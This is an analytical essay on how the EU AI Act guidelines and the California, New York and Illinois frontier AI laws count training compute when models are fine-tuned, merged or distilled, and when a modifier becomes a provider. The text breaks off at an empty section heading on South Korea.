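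This isn't true of every model, because the Commission can, on its own initiative, classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. Suppose it did so with a model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model would be a provider if it knew the original figure, since the limit would be 1.3 × 10^24. If the company could not know or estimate that figure, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^24 and the company would not be a provider.

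Another odd result is that, when the original model's training compute is unknown, the limit is a hundred times higher for a systemic-risk model than for an ordinary one. A modification of 10^23 FLOP therefore makes a company the provider if the original is an ordinary model, but not if it is a systemic-risk model. However, the provider of an ordinary model has much lighter duties, which are described below.

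The Act does little to help a modifier find out how much compute was used to train the original model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities covers computational resources. For the separate documentation given to companies that build on the model, the FAQ lists the model's intended tasks, architecture, parameters, formats, and the type and origin of its training data, but does not mention compute. A provider may therefore have to give the compute figure to the AI Office but not to the modifier, whose legal status depends on it. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from both documentation requirements.

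The modifier can often estimate the original model's training compute. For an open model it can see the number of parameters, and if the developer has published the number of training tokens, it can use the design formula. For the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the general margin of 30 per cent allows a true value between 5.0 × 10^23 and 9.4 × 10^23. One-third of the original compute could then correspond to anything from 3.5 to 6.5 trillion tokens. The guidelines do not say how hard a modifier must try before it can conclude that an estimate is impossible.

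Because the fixed amounts are usually much lower than the true limits, modifiers have a reason to find out how much compute was used to train the original model. The fixed amounts may also let an original provider discourage large modifications by keeping that figure secret. Orrick discusses how providers and licensees can divide responsibility by contract. In a negotiated licence, a clause requiring the provider to disclose its training compute, or at least a minimum figure, would easily solve the problem. But a company that downloads a model under standard terms usually can't ask for such a clause.

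### The duties that follow

For an ordinary general-purpose AI model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The European Commission bases this limit on a recital in the Act. Suppose a company trains the 8-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens. It has to document its own training and the data it added, adopt a copyright policy for those 6 trillion tokens and publish a summary of them. The original provider remains responsible for the original 15 trillion. If the modifying company is based outside the EU, it also has to appoint a representative in the EU.

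The open-source exemptions can reduce a modifier's duties further, to only the copyright policy and the data summary. For ordinary models, an error in the compute count therefore has fairly limited consequences.

If the original is a model with systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities once the modifier becomes its provider. The modifier must then comply with the full set of duties for models with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission of the compute it used, to two significant figures, and explain how it estimated that amount.

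The AI Office stated in its consultation draft that these duties are not limited to the modification, and that the modifier should assess the risks anew using any available information about the original model. The final guidelines omit this statement, but they do not limit the duties to the modification either. Assessing the whole model makes sense because a danger may come from the combination of old and new training. However, the section on modifiers gives them no right to see the original provider's risk assessment, so they may have to repeat work that provider has already done.

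If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that modifies it using 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has none of the duties of a model provider, while one that uses 1.01 × 10^25 has all of them. The two amounts differ by about 2 per cent, which is well within the error that the Commission accepts in estimates. A modifier can contest the presumption, as any other provider can. It might succeed if, for example, it had used the compute to turn a broad model into a much narrower one.

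Because of the transitional dates, a company that modifies a model may have to document its modification long before the original provider has to document the original model. The extra time to comply, until August 2027, covers only models that were already on the market when the duties began. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes a company that modifies such a "legacy" model past the one-third threshold and so creates a second model. If the company places that second model on the market after 2 August 2025, its duties begin at once.

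### From fixed amounts to a ratio

The AI Office's consultation draft of April 2025 used a different criterion, which set fixed amounts of compute for every modifier. At that stage, the AI Office proposed to treat models as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, so a third of that threshold was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Situation | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Original is an ordinary general-purpose model | Provider above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Provider above a third of the original compute |
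| Original has systemic risk | Provider above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Provider above a third of the original compute |
| Original is below 10^25 FLOP, but original and modification together exceed it | Systemic-risk duties if the modifier knows, or should know, the original compute | No such rule in the section on modifiers |

The change favoured modifiers. Under the draft, a company that trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion more tokens would have used 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP and become a provider. Under the final criterion it would not, because that is less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. For ordinary models whose original training used more than 10^23 FLOP, the limit is now at least ten times as high as the draft's. For systemic-risk models above 10^25 FLOP, the new limit is never lower than the old one.

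The draft had the advantage that a modifier could compare its own compute with a fixed number, knowing only the original model's class. It needed the original model's compute only for the third test in the table. When the Commission adopted the ratio, that figure became important for every modifier, so the final text needs a substitute when it is unknown. The substitute is the draft's fixed-number method, with the lower number raised tenfold to match the new 10^23 criterion.

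The draft refers to a third of "the training compute threshold for the original model", but the figures that follow in brackets are fixed at a third of the legal thresholds, whatever compute the original model used. Another comparison from the same law firm, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), misses the change between the draft and the final version. It says that both use a third of the original model's compute, which is an easy misreading of the draft's wording.

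The AI Office consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025, and the European Commission presented an earlier version of the guidelines to the member states on 30 June. The Commission says it also took account of advice from experts, including a group set up by its Joint Research Centre. It does not say whether the public responses, the governments or the experts persuaded it to adopt a ratio.

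It also does not explain why it dropped the third test in the table, which added the modification compute to the original compute. The AI Office had included that test because a provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to assess systemic risks. If another company's training then took the total past the threshold, nobody would have assessed the risks of the resulting model.

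## Which compute to add when models descend from other models

The one-third criterion is easiest to apply when one company trains a model from scratch and another modifies it once. But a company may modify a model that others have already modified, merge several models, or train its own model on another's outputs. It then has to decide which earlier training runs to add, and the EU texts often don't settle this. The cases below are invented unless they name a real model, and their figures are cumulative training compute except where the narrower definition matters.

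### Passing the threshold through a modification

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The modifier's compute is 22 per cent of the original, so the modifier does not meet the one-third criterion.

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission counts the compute used to train inherited weights, so the Act presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities. The resulting duties fall on the provider, but it is unclear who that is.

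On one reading, nobody has the stricter duties. This reading follows the criterion most literally and fits the wording of the European Commission's FAQ.

A regulator could also treat the modifier as the provider. CMS calls the one-third figure a rule of thumb, and the regulator could argue that moving a model into the class presumed to have high-impact capabilities is itself a significant change. This argument is weaker for a tiny modification. A model trained with 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP passes the threshold after a further 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and it is hard to believe that 0.2 per cent more training always changes the systemic risk.

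The guidelines name nobody as responsible for modifications below one-third. Orrick suggests this means the original provider remains responsible, even though another company did the work. The original provider might then have duties it doesn't know about, because the Act doesn't require a modifier to tell it anything.

Orrick sees an exception if the modifier sells the model under its own name. In their academic article *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. They argue that a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model by putting its own brand on it, but could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". On that view, the product's name could determine whether the modifier has to assess the risks of a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

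The Commission could also designate the model as posing systemic risk, but this would not settle the matter, because designation puts the duties on the provider too.

Hacker and Holweg approve of the AI Office's draft rule, which added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original, because it stops companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing a model's development among several actors. The final guidelines still prevent this if the company modifying the model works on the original provider's behalf, but not if the two are independent.

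For a single modification, this gap is fairly narrow. If the original model took O FLOP to train, the total passes the threshold when the modifier has used 10^25 − O FLOP, and the modifier meets the one-third criterion at O/3. The total passes the threshold first only if O is more than 7.5 × 10^24. With a smaller original, any modification that takes the total past 10^25 also makes the modifier a provider under the criterion. For example, a company that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 7 × 10^24 has used 57 per cent of the original compute. As a provider, it must count the inherited compute and notify the Commission of a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The largest total that can fall into the gap after one modification is about 1.33 × 10^25.

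### A chain of modifiers

Several successive modifiers can together add much more compute than one. Suppose company A trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, B modifies it with 0.9 × 10^24, and C modifies B's version with 1.1 × 10^24. B's compute is 30 per cent of A's, so B does not meet the criterion. C's compute is 28 per cent of the 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP used in total for B's version, but 37 per cent of the compute used for A's model. Whether C is a provider depends on whether A's model or B's version is "the original model", a phrase that the European Commission uses without defining it.

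The wording slightly favours A's model, because the guidelines contrast modifiers with "the original provider", and A is the only clear provider in the chain. But the Commission's reasoning favours B's version, because the Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of a model's training compute to change that model significantly, and C modified B's version.

The annex's rule on inherited weights mentions only cumulative training compute, which is not the definition used for ordinary models. If all three models were ordinary and B's version were counted as having only B's own 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, C's ratio would be 122 per cent. The Commission probably doesn't intend this, since A's training also updated the parameters that B passed on.

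If each company compares the compute it adds only with that of the latest version, compute can accumulate without limit. In the table, four companies in turn each add 33 per cent to the compute of the version they receive, starting from a model of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Modifier | Compute added (× 10^24) | New total (× 10^24) | Share of previous version | Share of first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.32 | 5.32 | 33% | 33% |
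| Second | 1.76 | 7.08 | 33% | 44% |
| Third | 2.33 | 9.41 | 33% | 58% |
| Fourth | 3.11 | 12.52 | 33% | 78% |

The total training compute more than triples and passes 10^25 FLOP, yet none of the four modifications meets the criterion. Four modifications can produce this result for any original model above about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas a single modification can do so only if the original is above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

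Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after pre-training may have accounted for 40 per cent of the compute behind o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. If a separate company had done all of that work, its ratio of added to original compute would have been 40/60, or 67 per cent, which meets the criterion. If two companies had done the work one after the other, each adding 29 per cent to the compute of the version it received, neither would have met the criterion.

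Measuring every modification against the first model has the opposite fault, because the limit stays the same however large the model becomes. In the table, the limit would stay at 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP, so a fifth company that added 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP would become a provider even though it had increased the total by only 11 per cent.

A possible compromise is to measure from the last version that had a provider, since that is the last version anyone had to document. C would then compare its work with A's model and become a provider. If B had used more than a third and become a provider, C would start from B's version. The guidelines contain no such rule. The AI Office's draft didn't need one, because it compared each modifier's compute with a fixed amount, regardless of the company's position in the chain.

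One company may also modify the same model repeatedly. If it trains A's model in three rounds of 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP, each round uses well under a third of the original compute, but together they use 40 per cent of it. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to add such rounds, and advises modifiers to keep track of them because elsewhere the Commission emphasises the whole lifecycle and cumulative compute.

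Adding the compute from every round is the better reading, because otherwise a company could divide one long training run into short ones and never become a provider. The lifecycle argument is not conclusive, because the Commission combines later work into one lifecycle only when the provider does it, and the question here is whether the company is a provider.

The company should add only the rounds of fine-tuning that went into the same model. Suppose it fine-tunes a supplier's model with 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP, then starts again from the supplier's second version and later from the third, using the same amount each time. It has used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, but each version of its product was fine-tuned with only 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

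If the rounds are added together, the company becomes a provider partway through the third. It must then document "the modification", which could mean the latest round or all three. If it means all three, the company needs records from before it had a duty to keep them.

### Merging models that share a base

Merging models can raise the compute total without further training. Suppose a company averages the weights of two models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the annex, the compute used to train both models counts, so the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The averaging takes a negligible amount of compute.

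If the company trained both models itself, it is the provider of the result and must notify the Commission. If it downloaded them from other developers, its position is less clear. Its own compute is close to zero, far below one-third of the original model's training compute, whichever model it treats as the original. But if the second model's training counted as part of modifying the first, the ratio would be 100 per cent.

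The company might also count as having developed a new model rather than modified an old one. It would then be the provider under the Act's general definition, which requires no minimum amount of compute. The European Commission's examples of providers include consortia and online repositories, but not a company that merges other people's models.

Plain averaging requires models whose weights are arranged in the same way, and developers often get them by fine-tuning copies of one base model. Suppose the two models share a base that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each was then trained with a further 1 × 10^24 FLOP.

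| Training run | Plain sum (× 10^24) | Each run counted once (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 5 + 5 | 5 |
| Further training of one copy | 1 | 1 |
| Further training of the other copy | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

The plain sum is above the threshold, and the total that counts the base only once is well below it. The difference grows with the number of models. Ten copies of the same base, each fine-tuned with 10^22 FLOP, have a plain sum of 5.01 × 10^25 FLOP, but training them took only 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

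The Commission does not address how to count the compute of a base that several models share. The Act refers to the computation "used for its training", and the developer of the base performed that computation only once. The annex also covers weight averaging, which a developer can apply to several snapshots from a single training run. If the snapshots are taken at 5.8, 5.9 and 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, adding their compute gives 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the compute of the entire run. The Commission is unlikely to have meant that, so counting each run once is the better reading.

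This still counts every ancestor's compute in full, however little that ancestor contributes. A company might make a weighted average from 95 per cent of a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and 5 per cent of one that took 8 × 10^24. If the two are unrelated, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, even if the result differs little from the first model. Counting each ancestor in proportion to its share would give 3.25 × 10^24. The annex has no such discount, and one would be hard to justify, because a model with a 5 per cent share of the average does not necessarily contribute 5 per cent of the capabilities.

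### Distillation from a larger model

The annex leaves the compute used to train a parent out of the student's total but counts the compute used to generate private data. Suppose a parent with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, generates 2 trillion tokens that its developer keeps private. Generating them takes 2 × 4×10^11 × 2×10^12 = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2×10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the parent's training counted too, the total would be 3.28 × 10^25 FLOP.

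The sum is fairly clear in this case, but the student model's legal status is less clear. Hacker and Holweg argue that distillation generally produces a new model, especially when a different company does it. That company would be the student's provider, regardless of the one-third criterion. They consider the possibility that DeepSeek distilled some of its models from OpenAI's, and conclude that these would clearly be new models even if they behaved very much like OpenAI's.

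Hacker and Holweg also suggest that a student of a model above the compute threshold for general-purpose AI models should count as having the required generality and capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This seems better than adding 3 × 10^25 FLOP to the student's total, because evidence about the student can show how much it inherited from its parent.

When a provider distils its own model, the student might belong to the parent's lifecycle, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. The provider would then have systemic-risk duties for the student because of the parent's 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the student is a separate model, its 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the threshold for those duties. The annex excludes the parent's training, which supports treating the student as separate. If the student starts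 from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens, that also supports treating it as separate, since such training amounts to a large pre-training run of its own.

One model can have both kinds of ancestor. A company might start with an open model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and train it further on the outputs of a much larger parent. Only the open model's compute then counts in full, even if most of the improvement comes from the parent.

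### Different definitions and estimation errors

Even with a single ancestor, the ratio depends on which of the European Commission's two definitions of training compute the modifier applies to each amount. Suppose the original model took 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for parameter updates and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private data, and the modifier then uses 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for updates and 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private data.

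| Modification compute (× 10^24) | Original, updates only (7.5) | Original, cumulative (9.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only (2.0) | 27% | 22% |
| Cumulative (2.8) | 37% | 31% |

The ratio exceeds one-third only if the modifier divides its cumulative compute by the compute used for the original's updates. The annex could be read to allow this mixture because its definition depends on the type of model. The original is an ordinary model, which suggests using the narrower figure for it, while the modified model's cumulative total of 1.18 × 10^25 suggests using the wider one. Giving "training compute" the same meaning on both sides of the comparison is more natural, and the modifier is then below one-third under either definition.

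A modifier could also mix the definitions by accident. It might estimate the original model's compute from published parameter and token counts, which may cover only pre-training, but calculate its own compute from hardware records that include data generation.

Estimation errors can have a larger effect. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent in each amount. If a modifier estimates a ratio of 0.30, the true ratio could be as low as 0.30 × 0.7/1.3 = 0.16 or as high as 0.30 × 1.3/0.7 = 0.56. The modifier would need an estimate below about 0.18 to be certain that the true ratio is below the criterion, or above about 0.62 to be certain that it is above.

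These limits assume that the two errors are as large as possible and in opposite directions. If the modifier uses the same method for both amounts, some errors cancel. For example, a mistake about the number of parameters does not change the ratio if the model is dense and its size is unchanged. These errors no longer cancel if the modifier uses hardware records for one amount and the design formula for the other. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which alone could change a ratio of 0.30 to 0.21 or 0.42.

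### Four counting rules compared

The next table applies four possible rules to the same cases. New compute counts only what the latest developer used. Whole ancestry counts every training run behind the weights once. The plain sum adds the parents' totals to any new compute, even if the parents share training runs. The ratio divides the new compute by the immediate parent's total. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for systemic risk is 10.

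| Case | New compute | Whole ancestry | Plain sum | Ratio to parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original of 9, modification of 2 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Company C, after A and B | 1.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 28% |
| Fourth modifier adding 33 per cent | 3.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 33% |
| Merger of two unrelated models | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0% |
| Merger of two models with a shared base | 0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 0% |
| Student trained from random weights | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | No parent weights |

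Counting only new compute is the simplest rule because developers need only their own records. But under this rule, none of the six cases comes near the threshold, although total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP for three of the models. A much lower limit for modifications would cover the companies that did some training, but not those that only merged models.

To calculate the ratio, a company also needs the parent model's total compute. The ratio keeps small modifiers out of scope and gives some idea of how much the latest company added. However, it ignores how the parent was made, so the fourth modifier in the chain gets the same result as the first.

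The plain sum differs from the compute of the whole ancestry only when the models share ancestors, and then it is too high. It can still be useful to a company that doesn't know the history of the models it merges. If the plain sum is below 10^25, the true total is too, so the company doesn't need to find out whether the models share a base.

The total compute used to train a model and all its ancestors is the best measure of the training behind its weights, but it cannot determine which companies should have the duties. If a company adds 10^21 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its version is above the threshold, and so is every other company's fine-tuned version of that model. If all these companies counted as providers, each would have to assess a model that the original provider has already assessed.

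The Commission in effect uses the whole ancestry to classify a model and the ratio to decide whether a modifier is its provider. In the 9 + 2 case, these tests give answers that don't fit together. The AI Office's draft connected them by also testing the combined total. This would have covered the modifier in the 9 + 2 case and the fourth modifier in the chain, if they could be expected to know the earlier compute. It would not have covered C. It is unclear whether it would have covered the merger of two unrelated models, since the company that merged them used almost no compute of its own.

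The draft's rule would also have applied to a company that passed the threshold with 0.2 per cent more training. An original provider is in the same position when a small update takes its own model past 10^25, though the result seems harsh. Either company can contest the presumption.

### Checking a model's ancestry

A company that counts only new compute can ignore a model's history, but the other rules require information about earlier models, and much of it has to come from documentation. According to Orrick, two standard forms call for information about modified or fine-tuned models: the documentation form in the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for providers, and the Commission's template for the public summary of training content.

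Records are likely to be poorest in chains of small modifications. B used less than a third of A's compute, so it has no provider's duty to document its work, and C may be unable to find out or estimate the total compute behind B's version. In that case, if the originals are ordinary models and B's version is the reference, the Commission's substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP applies. C's 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is far above that limit, so C would become a provider because B kept no records, although C's compute is actually 28 per cent of the total behind B's version.

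Because modifiers need not inform the original provider, Orrick recommends that providers use their licences to require reports on fine-tuning and to obtain a right to audit it. This may work for commercial models, but Orrick warns that extra contract terms could endanger the exemptions for open-source models, which apply only if users are free to modify and redistribute the models. The European Commission does allow open-source licences to require attribution, so a licence could require modifiers to credit the developer of the base model. This would help to establish a model's ancestry but not the amount of compute.

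Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose AI models and their modifications. If each entry listed a model's immediate parents and the compute of its latest training run, a company could trace the model's whole ancestry and count a shared base only once. To be useful for chains of modifications, the database would have to include those below the one-third threshold, which would require reports from companies that currently have no duty to report.

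Technical tests could help where records are missing or false. An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values, whereas two models trained from different random starting points do not normally have such similar weights. The comparison is harder after extensive further training, or if a developer has rearranged or removed some of the weights. An investigator who has access only to outputs can look for unusual answers that both models give, but these may also come from distillation or shared training data. Even a clear match would show only that the models are related, and the investigator would still need records or an estimate to work out the compute.

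Hacker and Holweg suggest another use for a retained copy of the base model, which is to test it alongside the modified version and find out whether a harmful output comes from the original model or from the later changes. This could help decide who is responsible for a fault, even when nobody can reconstruct the full compute total.

CADE reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to keep doing so after August 2026. The Office intends to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. A modifier that has calculated a ratio of 28 per cent has little reason to start such a discussion, so the Office may not learn about a chain until a member of that chain meets the criterion.

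## How American and Korean rules count the compute of modified models

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all attach duties to AI models at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. All four count later training as well as the original run. The three American laws have no equivalent of the EU's one-third criterion for modifiers, so it is uncertain whether a company that further trains another firm's model must count that firm's compute as well as its own. Two earlier American texts dealt explicitly with modified models, but neither is in force.

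### Two abandoned rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the state's current law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

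A modifier could have applied the fine-tuning test from its own records if it knew that the original was a covered model. The fixed amount, which would have excluded small modifiers, was 30 per cent of the main threshold, close to the one-third that the AI Office proposed for the EU in April 2025. But the test applied only if the original was already above 10^26 operations. If a company had added 5 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, the test would not have applied, although the total would have been 1.4 × 10^26.

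The second text was an export rule that the US Department of Commerce issued in January 2025. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Published weights were exempt. A company that built a closed model on published weights came under the rule only if its further training was substantial, so fine-tuning alone did not make it count all of the open model's compute.

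This makes sense for an export control, because anyone abroad could already download the open model, and a licence could keep only the results of the new training from them. The argument does not apply well to safety duties, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous if the modified model inherited it from the original. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

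### How California counts

California's current law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't lower its total by having its chips calculate in whole numbers.

The total must include compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that works only on its own model adds up all of that model's training.

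California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, reward models or merging, and the state has no equivalent of the European Commission's annex. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and another 8 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The EU would count both, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26. California's total depends on whether generating data is part of "the original training run", and a developer could reasonably argue that it is not.

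Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments. In both California and New York, the revenue test only separates the heavier duties from the lighter ones, so Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) goes too far when it describes the two states' laws as not applying to small developers.

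### Whether a modifier inherits the original compute

The dispute comes from a second definition. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the law was enacted, relies on those words. If the person in question must have used 10^26 operations, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has no duties, however large the original was. The post predicts that most big companies outside the AI industry will license a model and customise it whatever the law requires, because building one is expensive and difficult. A reader objected in the comments, quoting the clause on what the total includes and asking why the original training run would not count for someone fine-tuning the model.

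Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the statute "seems" to add the base model's compute to the modified model's total, but sees problems whether or not it does. Airbnb uses Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, extensively. If Qwen were above the compute threshold and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, Airbnb might become a frontier developer, and a large one given its revenue. Alibaba had not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could calculate the total. If the base model's compute does not count, however, companies such as Cursor, which sells a programming tool, could offer products close to the frontier without the law's oversight.

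Some law firms advise companies to assume the wider reading. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) tells companies that "train or substantially modify" large models to treat the law as a priority, and JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* recommends estimating cumulative compute for every model a firm has fine-tuned or modified. This advice is sensible but is weak evidence of what the law means, since a lawyer risks little by telling a client to keep records.

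The wording gives some support both to counting inherited compute and to excluding it. If inherited compute counted, the words about what "the person has used" would seem unnecessary, because the legislature could have defined a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model. But those words may be there to cover a developer that has begun a large run and not yet finished it, which would explain "or intends to use". The definition also refers back to the "technical specifications" for frontier models, which include the clause on adding the compute of the original run.

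Counting only the person's own compute fits the definition of a developer slightly better. The clause on later training still has a purpose on that reading, because it makes a company add the compute of its own later training to that of its own original run. But the reading also means, awkwardly, that a model can be above 10^26 and therefore be a frontier model even though no one who worked on it is a frontier developer.

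The wider reading, by contrast, covers too much, because even light fine-tuning of a model above 10^26 would make a company a frontier developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the current number of such models at a handful, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test would not limit the heavier duties to AI companies either. *Out of Control* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers.

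Out of Control also raised the concern that an original developer might have to publish a new report whenever a stranger modified its model. Under the enacted text, the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, meaning makes it available to others. The stranger does that, not the original developer, so the concern seems overdone. The law sets no numerical threshold for a "substantially modified" version. A large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides, so two companies could decide differently.

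Curl suggests adding up all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and exclude Airbnb. Curl expects California's Department of Technology to make such changes, but under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department only sends recommendations to the legislature. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition through regulations, according to a comparison of drafts from the California Legislature.

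On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider how early a company can tell whether the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two considerations favour counting only a company's own compute, which it can estimate before it starts. The third is less clear-cut, because outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute of the original run from published figures but rarely know how much a modifier used.

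### New York's clause on distillation

New York's legislature at first covered models that copy another model's abilities, but later dropped the subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier Senate print had no $5 million minimum, so a model distilled at any compute cost, even for a student's homework project, could have qualified.

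The bill measured compute cost at average American cloud prices at the start of training. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Five million dollars then buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so a company could distil a frontier model using less compute than that and stay outside the definition. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million. If the price fell to $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost about $97 million, and the model would no longer count as a frontier model.

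Compute cost also covered only the "final training run". If that meant the modifier's own run, a modification of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, so the modified model would not have met the $100 million test, however much the original had cost.

The distillation clause applied only if the parent model itself met the 10^26 test, so distilling a model that was already a student did not count. More importantly, the duties fell only on large developers, which had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling another firm's frontier model would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have stopped a company that had already spent heavily from releasing a smaller student that the law did not cover.

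Under one provision, which resembled the treatment of chemical sites, a company that bought the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the large developer and took over the duties. Fine-tuning under an ordinary licence would not have had this effect.

According to Pozza, Scott and White, the governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 but had negotiated changes, which passed the second chamber in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue test, the clause on later training and the phrase "the person has used". The dispute over California's wording therefore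 applies to New York's law too.

Both states now face the question of whether a distilled model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Curl argues that officials may need to count it, because a company could otherwise train a large model and release only a capable student below the threshold. This is hard to derive from the current wording. The student has its own original training run, and the teacher is not a "preceding" model, meaning one that the developer goes on to modify. The argument is even harder to make in New York, which removed an explicit distillation clause.

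New York may be able to settle the question about modifiers more quickly than California. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law, which could explain whose compute counts. Small modifiers also risk less in New York, because the law's civil penalties for missing reports and similar breaches apply only to large frontier developers.

### Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It is the first of the state laws to require independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds are close to those of the other two state laws.

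The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from an earlier stage of the bill's passage, defines a frontier model as California does, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations and the same clause on later training. The one difference that matters for modifiers is in the definition of a frontier developer. The bill defines this as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such models, and omits the words about what the person has used, or intends to use.

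That removes the best textual argument for ignoring inherited compute. A modifier in Illinois could still argue that it must itself be "using" the computing power, and that it used only its own. But the specifications expressly include the original run, so the argument is weaker than in California. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence, in which case a difference in style could give the same company duties in Illinois but not in California.

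The revenue condition is again more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. Under the engrossed text, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement from 2027, and must publish a framework and commission a yearly audit from 2028. A modifier whose total includes the original model's compute could therefore have to pay for an audit of how it manages risks in a model that it mostly did not build.

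### South Korea

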